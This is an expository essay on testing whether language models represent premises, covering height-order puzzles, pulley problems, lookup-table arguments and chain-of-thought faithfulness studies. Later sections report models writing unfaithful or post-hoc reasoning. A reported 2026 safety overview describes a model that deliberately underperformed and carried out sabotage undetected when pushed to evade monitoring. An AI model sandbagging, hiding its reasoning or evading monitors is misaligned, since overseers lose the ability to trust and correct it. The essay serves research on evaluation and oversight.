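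Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may draw on several coherent orders, using different ones on different occasions. By their estimate, OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of nearly five orders for city populations, while the two Gemma models used one. Models learn city populations in training, so the study doesn't show how they handle premises. But its findings do mean that 55 per cent is a point of comparison, not a prediction of how a model without a single order will behave. A model that reasons in writing could also produce a mixture of orders. It might build a complete order in every fresh copy but make different mistakes each time, so its combined answers would contain circles.

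The tester should also check each set of answers separately. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), five models chose which of two moral violations was worse. The researchers collected 12 sets of choices from each model by varying the severity and order of the violations. In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model was more likely to choose fitted a single ranking of the seven moral principles. Random choices would fit one about 0.2 per cent of the time, so the models' choices were far from random. But only eight sets fitted a ranking when the model also had to give one option a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair.

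When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate sets. Swapping the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Moral choices have no agreed right order, so this instability may not extend to heights, but averaging could produce the same error there.

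### Unstated details, unstated pairs and open questions

In *DREAM*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2021) used follow-up questions to look for mental models in Macaw, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights. They gave it short social situations, then asked what motivated the people involved, how those people would feel afterwards, which social norm applied and what would probably happen next. Crowdworkers judged 43 per cent of the resulting statements accurate and 42 per cent consistent with one another. Gu and colleagues concluded that Macaw did not form clear mental models of the situations.

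But the situations did not state the answers, so the questions tested general knowledge about people as well as the ability to combine information. A model could follow a story and still guess wrong about someone's feelings. The researchers also trained a model, DREAM, to produce such descriptions, and its statements were 67 per cent accurate and 71 per cent consistent. Adding them to the input improved Macaw's answers to the original questions by only 1 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that Macaw could often answer those questions without a good description of the situation, or that it made little use of the one it received.

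WorldSense came much closer to the height example. Benchekroun and colleagues described the order of up to five people, objects or events through scrambled statements about which ones were adjacent. They asked models whether an unstated relation was true, whether a description contradicted itself, and whether the description settled a question or left it open. They put each problem in a new conversation and gave every description once with each possible answer. Guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 75.6 per cent, Llama 2's chat model 56.2 and GPT-3.5 55.6.

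In the control, GPT-4 made few errors when it received an ordered list, so most of its mistakes seem to come from working out the order. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made many errors even with the list, and Llama 2 also answered "false" to more than 80 per cent of the questions about unstated relations. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about how they represented the scrambled statements. All three models did worse on contradictory and incomplete descriptions, and GPT-4 tended to treat open questions as settled.

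The design prevented models from succeeding by using only the description or only the question. It does not seem to have blocked a shortcut that uses the question and a single statement, the rule that an object mentioned only on the left is further left. This rule always works with three objects in a row, so the high scores are weaker evidence of a unified representation than they seem. Two of the models scored near chance, so they did not use even this rule reliably.

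Benchekroun and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on a million similar problems, which raised its average score to 77.4 per cent. It also improved on orders of six, though its training had included orders of at most five, and on questions about who came first or last, which its training had not included. A shortcut fitted to the training questions would probably not help with new ones, so this is some evidence that the model had learned a more general way to handle orders. The model did not improve on arrangements that do not form a line. These models all date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

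### Changed statements and new viewpoints

A tester can also change one statement and ask the original question again. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) did this with two-person conversations in *PRAGWORLD*. In one example, the first speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the reply changes from "he didn't" to "he did". They made seven types of small change, including swapping two objects and replacing "all" with "some". They wrote 500 test conversations by hand and produced another 2,114 partly by computer.

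A model got credit for a group only if it answered correctly about the original conversation and every altered version. On the handwritten set, Phi-3.5-mini answered correctly for 79 per cent of the originals and 74 per cent of the altered conversations, but for only 49 per cent of whole groups. It shared the best whole-group result among the ten models with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-3.5 fell from 71 per cent on the originals to 43 per cent on whole groups.

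Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 75 per cent of the time and makes independent errors would answer five questions in a row correctly only 24 per cent of the time. The models also did not generally ignore the changes. Phi-3.5-mini was right 74 per cent of the time both when the change reversed the answer and when it left the answer the same. If it had just repeated its original answer, it would have done badly when the answer reversed.

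Some of the smaller models simply tended to answer "no". Llama-3.2-3B was right on 99 per cent of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17 per cent of those whose answer was "yes". Vashistha and colleagues also switched off part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5-mini and found seven layers where this improved accuracy. They suspect that these layers encode shortcuts, but switching them off might instead have changed how readily the model answers "yes". The study included only one closed model, GPT-3.5, and its open models were small, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models handle changed statements.

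Questions about a new viewpoint require a model to transform the situation, not just update it. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated homes in eight languages and tests 13 models on six levels of question. At the lowest level, the model gives facts about single objects. At higher levels, it has to say where things are from another viewpoint, work out what has changed after a series of actions, and produce a structured list of the whole scene.

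The models did much worse on the viewpoint questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 per cent of the basic questions in English but around a quarter of those about viewpoint. Whenever a model scored above 40 per cent on the basic questions in a language, its viewpoint score was less than half as high. Most of these models did better on the higher levels, including one that required them to list the scene after an imagined change. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 98 per cent of those listing tasks in English, compared with about 15 per cent of the viewpoint questions.

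The lists mainly record which objects are in or on which others, whereas the viewpoint questions depend on directions. A model could produce a good list without having stored the directions, so these results don't show that the models had stored the scene and couldn't rotate it.

Pan and colleagues also tested at least three native speakers of each language, who had only the text and could not take notes. They scored zero on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages and about 41 per cent on questions about changes. The researchers attribute this to limited working memory. The sample is small, and the researchers counted skipped questions as wrong. Still, people can imagine a room from the other side, so failing these questions doesn't by itself show that a person or model can't represent a scene.

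Reasoning in writing raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on viewpoint questions from 10 to 43 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 16 percentage points. It also made many models worse at producing the structured list. Mistral-7B's output was in a valid format 70 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 7 per cent when it reasoned first. A tester who looked only at the scores might mistake this formatting problem for a failure to understand the scene.

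### Removing one shortcut at a time

Unfamiliar material can show which shortcut a model uses, especially if the tester removes cues in stages. Robertson and Wolff (2025) did this with pulley problems in *LLM world models are mental*. They described each system of ropes and pulleys in the code for drawing it, a format in which models had probably seen few such problems. They asked the models for the system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

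In the first experiment, the answer was always a whole number from one to five. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for random guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys. Estimating more for more pulleys is a sensible rule because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage, but it fails when some pulleys only redirect the rope. The models largely ignored irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling.

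In the second experiment, each working system appeared beside a jumble of the same parts, and the models had to choose the one with the greater mechanical advantage. Counting parts could not help them. They were right 81 per cent of the time, but their explanations often cited features that could not justify the choice. For example, GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the system had more pulleys, when both had three.

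A model could reject a jumble just because it looks disordered, so in the third experiment the wrong system was also neatly connected but transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51 per cent. GPT-4o itself scored 55 per cent, slightly better than chance, but Robertson and Wolff had shown every pair ten times, five with the working system on the left and five with it on the right. If GPT-4o had understood some of the systems, it should have tended to do well on the same pairs in both arrangements. It did not (the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant), so they attribute the small advantage to chance.

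This sequence is good evidence that the models' success in the second experiment did not depend on tracing how force passes through the ropes. It is weaker evidence about why they failed. Diagrams are hard to convey in code, and a model might know how pulleys work but be unable to tell from coordinates which parts touch. The third experiment also tested only two models, both from 2024. A tester can follow the same stages with the height test, beginning with pairs that include Ana or Eve, going on to Ben and Dee, and then switching to the alternative premises that put Dee above Ben.

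### What the answers leave open

Follow-up questions can distinguish shortcuts from the other two methods but are much less useful for telling those two apart. A model that ranked all five people while reading and a model that stored four links can both answer that two people come between Ana and Dee. If the second model joins its links without error, its ten pairwise answers will also fit one order. Qin and colleagues had to alter models' internal states to get evidence that models usually join links on demand.

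Leaving out a premise might hint at whether a model represents all the people in a single order. Without "Ben is taller than Cal", nothing connects Ana and Ben to the other three people. A tester could still make the model choose who is taller in each of the six pairs with one person from each group. Of the 64 possible patterns of answers, ten fit a single order that respects the remaining premises. A model that had already settled on one such order would always produce one of those ten, while a model that guessed separately about each pair would do so about 16 per cent of the time. But a model with only separate links might also give consistent answers, for example if it always chose whichever person the text mentioned first.

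A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. The model may have no representation of the order, or it may have one that doesn't affect its answer to that question. It may also use the order but then miscount or give its answer in the wrong format. Contradictory answers don't settle the matter either. When Qin and colleagues planted a false memory about a mother and daughter, it changed the answer in one direction only, although the links between the roles remained intact. Controls such as the ordered list can rule out some of these explanations. If a model passes every control and still fails the follow-ups, a tester can conclude only that it did not use a suitable representation under those conditions.

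### Keeping the questions unexpected

A follow-up question stops being unexpected once models are trained on it. The question about Alice's brother lost much of its value soon after publication, and the questions about Cal's departure or Fay's arrival could too. Robertson and Wolff therefore share their pulley diagrams only with researchers who ask for them. This protects the test but makes it harder for others to check the results. They also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar problems.

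A program can easily change the names and the order in height premises and work out the right answers, but the type of question stays the same. A model trained on thousands of questions about how many people come between two others may learn a shortcut for that type. The tester therefore has to keep inventing new types of question or hold some back from training.

Good follow-up questions are harder to generate automatically for ordinary text. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that questions a model about its own explanations. In one example, a Jewish person at a charity dinner donates items for auction and a Sikh person hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model names the Sikh person, but it writes in its explanation that the Jewish person is giving items. The system breaks the text and the explanation into short statements of who did what,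 looks for statements that connect, and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether donating items implies giving items. It also predicts which answer would be consistent with the explanation.

Villa and colleagues tried the system on 20 questions and had people rate the follow-ups. In the best version, 18 of 40 follow-ups (45 per cent) were clear, could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. When a language model wrote the follow-ups without the intermediate steps, 23 of 60 (38 per cent) met this standard, which is a small difference for so few questions. The system's main advantage was that it more often produced nothing instead of a bad question, and a tester can easily discard a blank. Excluding blanks, 64 per cent of the system's follow-ups were good, compared with 41 per cent of those written without the intermediate steps.

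The ratings measure the quality of the questions, not how often the model contradicted itself. Villa and colleagues also point out that a consistent explanation may not be faithful. A model could describe the same plausible method every time but use a different one to reach its answers. Their follow-ups test whether an explanation is consistent, while the questions about Cal and Fay test whether a model can use the premises in a new way.

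## What can be concluded when internal states cannot be observed

Outside researchers cannot read or change the internal states of the strongest closed models. They see the answers and, at most, part of the reasoning text. They have to use what a model writes to infer how it combines premises, because they can't swap the vectors for two people in the model, as Qin and colleagues did with Beth and Eve. Psychologists had the same problem with people, and in the late 1970s they argued about whether behaviour could ever reveal the form of a mental representation.

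### How different representations can predict the same behaviour

Psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like format or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not settle the question. A theory must specify both a representation and the processes that use it before it can predict behaviour, and a change in the processes can compensate for a difference in the representation.

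According to *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, someone who wants to know whether two lines cross can prove a theorem, solve a pair of equations, or draw the lines and look. All three methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one the person used.

Anderson's proof involves three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another, and decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. The response is then

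R = D(T(E(S))).

Now suppose that a rival theory uses a different format and an encoding process E*. The rival has to preserve every distinction that the original theory makes. There must be a one-to-one conversion f from the original format to the new one, and an inverse f⁻¹ that a machine could compute, such that E*(S) = f(E(S)). The rival can then use the processes

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))) and D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)).

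The conversions cancel out, so D*(T*(E*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus S. The rival also goes through matching steps, and it predicts the same response times if its conversions are fast enough. Anderson thought that in practice a simpler process could usually do the same job without the conversions.

He applied this to an experiment in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. On an imagery theory, a person stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid upright in small steps. On a propositional theory, the person stores a list of lines and angles and changes the number that records the tilt, also in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted further.

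The same thing can happen with the height premises. Suppose one theory is that a model stores the order Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve, and another is that it stores the four links between neighbours. Here f lists the neighbours in the order, and f⁻¹ joins the links into a line. A model that stores the whole order could take longer over distant pairs because it scans the order one person at a time, from Ben down to Dee, even though the longer times seem to favour links. A model that stores links could do better on distant pairs, which seems to favour a stored order, if it follows the links down from Ana to each person, counts them, and compares the two counts with some error.

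### Why behaviour can still rule out shortcuts

Anderson's argument applies only to theories that preserve the relevant distinctions, and many shortcuts do not. For example, a model that only counts how often each person appears as taller and as shorter stores the same counts for the original premises and for the alternative set that puts Dee above Ben, so no later process can distinguish the two sets.

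Suppose that a tester asks who is taller, Ben or Dee, once with each set of premises. A model with identical records will answer "Ben" with the same probability p both times. It is right with probability p on the original set and 1 − p on the alternative set, so the probability that it is right on both is

p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4.

A model that kept only those counts would answer all ten matched pairs of questions correctly less than once in a million attempts, if each question were asked in a fresh copy of the conversation. Answering all ten pairs correctly would therefore be strong evidence against any method that keeps only those counts, whatever the model does with them afterwards.

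A similar test can provide evidence that a model doesn't store a single definite order. Without the premise "Ben is taller than Cal", ten orders fit the remaining premises. A model that has stored only one of them has no record of which comparisons the premises settled, so it can't reliably answer that the order of Ben and Cal is undetermined. But a model that stores all ten orders, or marks the missing comparison, can give the same answers as a model that stores links.

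Someone who cannot observe a model's internal states can often detect a shortcut, but has much more trouble telling whether the model combined the premises in advance or only when a question required it, because both methods preserve what the premises state.

### Time, simplicity and cost

Anderson's argument quickly drew replies. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, thought the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

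Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, describes two hypothetical theories that predict the same response times. The first uses an equation added for that purpose, while in the second the times correspond to the number of operations that the process performs. He thinks that any psychologist would prefer the second. In his terms, two theories are "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same responses to the same inputs. Psychologists want strong equivalence, meaning that the theory also describes how the person arrives at the response.

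On this criterion, response times that grow with distance favour links, because explaining them with a stored order requires the extra assumption that the order is scanned slowly. But people may disagree about which assumptions are extra. Anderson thought that changing a letter's recorded tilt in small steps was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture of it in small steps.

The criterion is also harder to apply to transformers than to people. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so an immediate answer takes about the same amount of computation for neighbours as for Ana and Eve, and its timing is weak evidence. An outside observer can get something like a response time only from written reasoning, where the number of tokens can vary.

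Counting operations also assumes that the steps in a theory correspond to steps in the system. Buller raises a related problem for psychology in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. He argues that people can't consistently claim that computational models explain the mind and deny that kinds of computational state correspond to kinds of brain state.

Anderson suggested simplicity and efficiency as further criteria, but found that they conflicted. Simplicity favoured one abstract format for both pictures and words, because a theory would then need only one set of laws. Efficiency favoured three formats. He gave the example of the programming language INTERLISP, which has lists for symbolic structures, arrays for spatial information and strings for sequences, because storing everything as lists would slow the computer down. He hoped that such criteria might show how many formats people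 use, but doubted that they could show what those formats are.

He answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Even his original position leaves room for progress, because a theory with equivalents can still make false predictions, and when it does, its equivalents are wrong too. Pylyshyn adds that a claim can be true or false even if nobody can test it yet. This applies to claims about closed models, because their developers can run experiments that outsiders can't.

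### How large a lookup table would have to be

A model might also give the right answers without reasoning at all. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up its replies in an enormous table of inputs and outputs. If such a machine could match the behaviour of an intelligent person, behaviour alone can't prove that a system is intelligent. Beckmann and Queloz note that people who think language models rely on surface statistics are in effect treating them as approximations of Block's machine.

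A language model could not do this with the height problems. If a tester draws five names from a list of 1,000, the names can fill the five places in the order in

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁴

ways. Four premises can come in 24 orders, and there are ten pairs to ask about, which makes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ cases. At one bit for each yes-or-no answer, the table would take up about 30 million gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each would have room for only about one fifteen-thousandth of it.

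However, the table doesn't need to include the names. Suppose that a model labels people by the order in which they appear in the text, so that Cal is person 1 and Dee is person 2. It then needs an entry only for each order of the premises and each pair, which is 24 × 10 = 240 entries. For n people, the number is

(n − 1)! × n(n − 1)/2.

| People | Orders of the premises | Pairs | Entries without names |
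|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| 10 | 362,880 | 45 | 16 million |
| 15 | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 105 | 9.2 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 190 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

A model could easily memorise 240 patterns during training. It would still have to detect that two premises both mention Cal, but it would not have to work out any order. With 20 people, even this smaller table is far too large to memorise.

Longer orders don't exclude short rules, though. The two rules that score 95 per cent on five people take a couple of sentences to state however many people there are, and they still do better than guessing when there are 20. A tester therefore needs both long orders, to exclude memorised patterns, and questions on which the likely shortcuts fail.

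Training can push a network away from memorisation. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens. This makes it less likely that a network solves new problems using a giant table of memorised answers, but a more compact method can also be a shortcut.

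When a person answers questions about five heights correctly, we assume they have not memorised 240 patterns. Millière and Buckner argue that tests designed for people depend on such assumptions, which may not hold for models. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to recognise what other people believe. One study found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard false-belief stories, but another found that minor changes to the stories made its performance much worse.

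### Whether the reasoning text fills the gap

A chain of thought may not show outside observers how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model writes that Ben is taller than Cal, that Cal is taller than Dee, and that Ben is therefore taller than Dee. It seems to have combined the two premises, but it may have reached its answer in another way and then written a plausible justification.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test in which researchers cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and see what answer it gives. If further sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it already. The paper cautions that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached the answer, and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. For example, a model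 might join the links about Ben and Dee internally and then accurately describe what it did. The test also requires control over the reasoning text, which outsiders may not have with a closed model.

Some researchers have used the easier check of comparing the model's answers with and without written reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this comparison can mislead. The two answers mostly matched on questions where the model already had a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak. Models have no earlier beliefs about invented people like Ben and Dee, so matching answers may also be a poor guide in the height example.

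Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints or editing the text. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so one answer must be yes and the other no. They told 15 models to think step by step and collected ten responses to each question.

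In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the example response, it correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked the reverse, whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no, on the grounds that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the reverse.

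The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points. And the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against that tendency. These are some of the rates they found:

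| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The models that reason at length did best, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens than with a smaller one. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but sometimes invented reasons to answer yes or no with the larger one.

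Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the contradictions. The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, and therefore what it concludes. But they also report that probes could partly detect the tendency towards yes or no before the reasoning began. Some of the pairs were also flagged by chance. When they collected many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 per cent of the pairs still met the conditions.

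A low rate of inconsistent answers doesn't show that the remaining explanations are faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model that ranked people alphabetically and then wrote a chain of premises to justify the ranking would pass the test, because it would answer both questions consistently.

The height premises would make a cleaner version of this test, because all the facts are in the prompt. If a model wrote different facts about Ben and Dee depending on the direction of the question, it would be misreporting the prompt, and differences in what it had learned could not explain the error.

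The same study also found that models sometimes take "illogical shortcuts" on hard maths problems, reaching a correct conclusion through a step that doesn't justify it and not acknowledging the gap. When the researchers showed a model the step separately, it classified the step as illogical. So a correct answer may depend on a guess even when the model gives pages of working.

A model may also have memorised the answer it gives. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which reasoning and retrieval competed to determine a model's answer. When retrieval dominated, the model could write an explanation for an answer it had memorised. Testing with newly invented premises reduces this risk, but using a published test like the one about Alice's brother does not.

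### Reasoning text in newer models

Most of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and outsiders can't assume that models' written reasoning has since become more revealing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect from what it did and wrote. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

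OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's statement concerns misbehaviour, so it isn't direct evidence about how Astra combines premises. But a model with more control over its reasoning text can more easily write reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

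OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Comparing Ben with Dee is such a task, since a capable model can probably do it without writing anything. The text should be more informative on problems too long for the model to solve internally, because the model then has to use what it writes.

A change in architecture could let models do more reasoning without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Looping gives a model more computation steps before it produces the next token, so it could combine more premises without showing that reasoning in the text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take the technique further until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They did not necessarily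 think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

### What outsiders can still learn

Researchers who can't observe a model's internal states can still choose the premises and the questions. Error patterns are their strongest evidence against a particular shortcut, if they predict beforehand which problems the shortcut will get wrong. For example, Lin and colleagues could predict that subtracted variables would cause errors even when the number of steps stayed the same. Errors are weaker evidence that a model uses a particular sound method. Checking whether all ten answers fit one order, for instance, can't show when the model worked out that order.

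A tester who cannot observe a model's internal states can still intervene by changing the premises. If the tester replaces "Cal is taller than Dee" with a premise that reverses the answer, and the model's answer changes, the model must be responding to that premise or to something that correlates with it. Repeating this for every premise shows which premises affect which answers. Answers that change with the premises are good evidence against memorisation, but the test is unlikely to show whether the model uses a single ranking or a set of separate links, because the answers should change in the same way in both cases.

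When a model writes out its reasoning, the length of the text can show whether it reconstructs the whole order or joins only the links it needs. The tester should vary the number of people in the order and the distance between the two people in the question separately. Suppose the two people are always two steps apart but the order grows from 5 people to 20. A model that reconstructs the whole order has to place 19 links instead of 4, so its text should get much longer. A model that joins only the links it needs uses two in both cases. If the tester instead keeps 20 people and increases the distance, the text should grow if the model joins only the necessary links and stay about the same length if it reconstructs the whole order.

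This is moderately strong evidence about the method in the text, but weak evidence about what the model had stored before it began to write. A model can also spend tokens searching a long list or checking its answer. Where developers hide the text but report the number of reasoning tokens, outsiders can still run the test, though they can't check what the extra tokens were for.

Researchers can also study open models as stand-ins for closed ones, since outsiders can use probes and interventions only on open models. This approach is most convincing when very different open models work the same way. Qin and colleagues found similar results in 11 models from three families, which makes it more plausible that closed models also give each person a single role.

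Other findings vary too much between models to carry over to a closed model with confidence. Zhou's intervention worked more than twice as often in one open model as in another. Kim and colleagues found that two small Qwen models suppressed the shared term of a syllogism at a different place from the other models tested. Even models from the same company can have similar scores but behave differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 were about equally accurate on the reversed comparisons, but the newer model gave four times as many unfaithful pairs. If a closed model also has a different architecture, such as a looped one, a standard open transformer is an even less reliable guide to it.

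An open model is a more useful stand-in for a closed one if the two share an unusual pattern of errors, especially on problems chosen after researchers have identified the open model's mechanism. Anderson's argument still applies, since a different mechanism could produce the same errors, but each new correct prediction leaves fewer plausible alternatives.

Developers sometimes publish evidence about the internal states of their closed models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, who found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they strongly amplified it, the model generated statements that it was the bridge. Such evidence can be much stronger than anything outsiders could get from the model's answers, but outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to test and publish.

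### When several explanations fit the same network

Access to internal states makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it. Anderson allowed that physiological evidence might one day settle the dispute over mental images, but he thought the evidence of his time could not. For example, studies of brain damage suggested that the right hemisphere was better at spatial tasks. It might hold information in a picture-like format, or it might hold only the procedures for spatial tasks, which could work on propositions. Likewise, disabling an attention head can show that a model needs it for a task without showing what format the information is in.

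Researchers can record every number in an open model, which no one can do with a brain. But Millière and Buckner point out that even a complete mathematical description of a model would not by itself explain its behaviour. Researchers also have to group the numbers into parts and say what each part does, and more than one grouping may fit the same numbers.

Suppose researchers find a direction along which Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve have the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The model may have ranked them by height, or it may have compared all ten pairs and, for each person, subtracted the number of taller people from the number of shorter people and halved the result. Ben is taller than three people and shorter than one, so the second method also gives him (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the model answers by comparing these values, changing Ben's value will have the same effect under either explanation.

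A more selective intervention could help distinguish a model that uses only ranks from one that also stores and uses the ten comparisons individually. In the second case, researchers should be able to make the model answer that Dee is taller than Ben while it still answers that Ben is taller than Cal and Cal is taller than Dee. No set of ranks can produce those three answers together. But failing to find such an intervention would not prove that the comparisons aren't there, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

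Backup mechanisms cause a different problem. A model might have both a complete ranking and the four links, and be able to answer from either. Researchers who remove only one would see no change and may conclude that the part they removed plays no role. They would have to remove both to find that the model can use each of them.

Recent studies of real models have left similar ambiguities. The answer "granddaughter" in the mixed family descriptions might mean that the model had not yet drawn a conclusion, or that it had stored one at the full stop. If Kim and colleagues had tested GPT-2's syllogism circuit only on true premises, it would have seemed a complete explanation. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers have not yet agreed on a framework for interpreting such results, so two teams could describe the same components differently even if neither made an experimental mistake.
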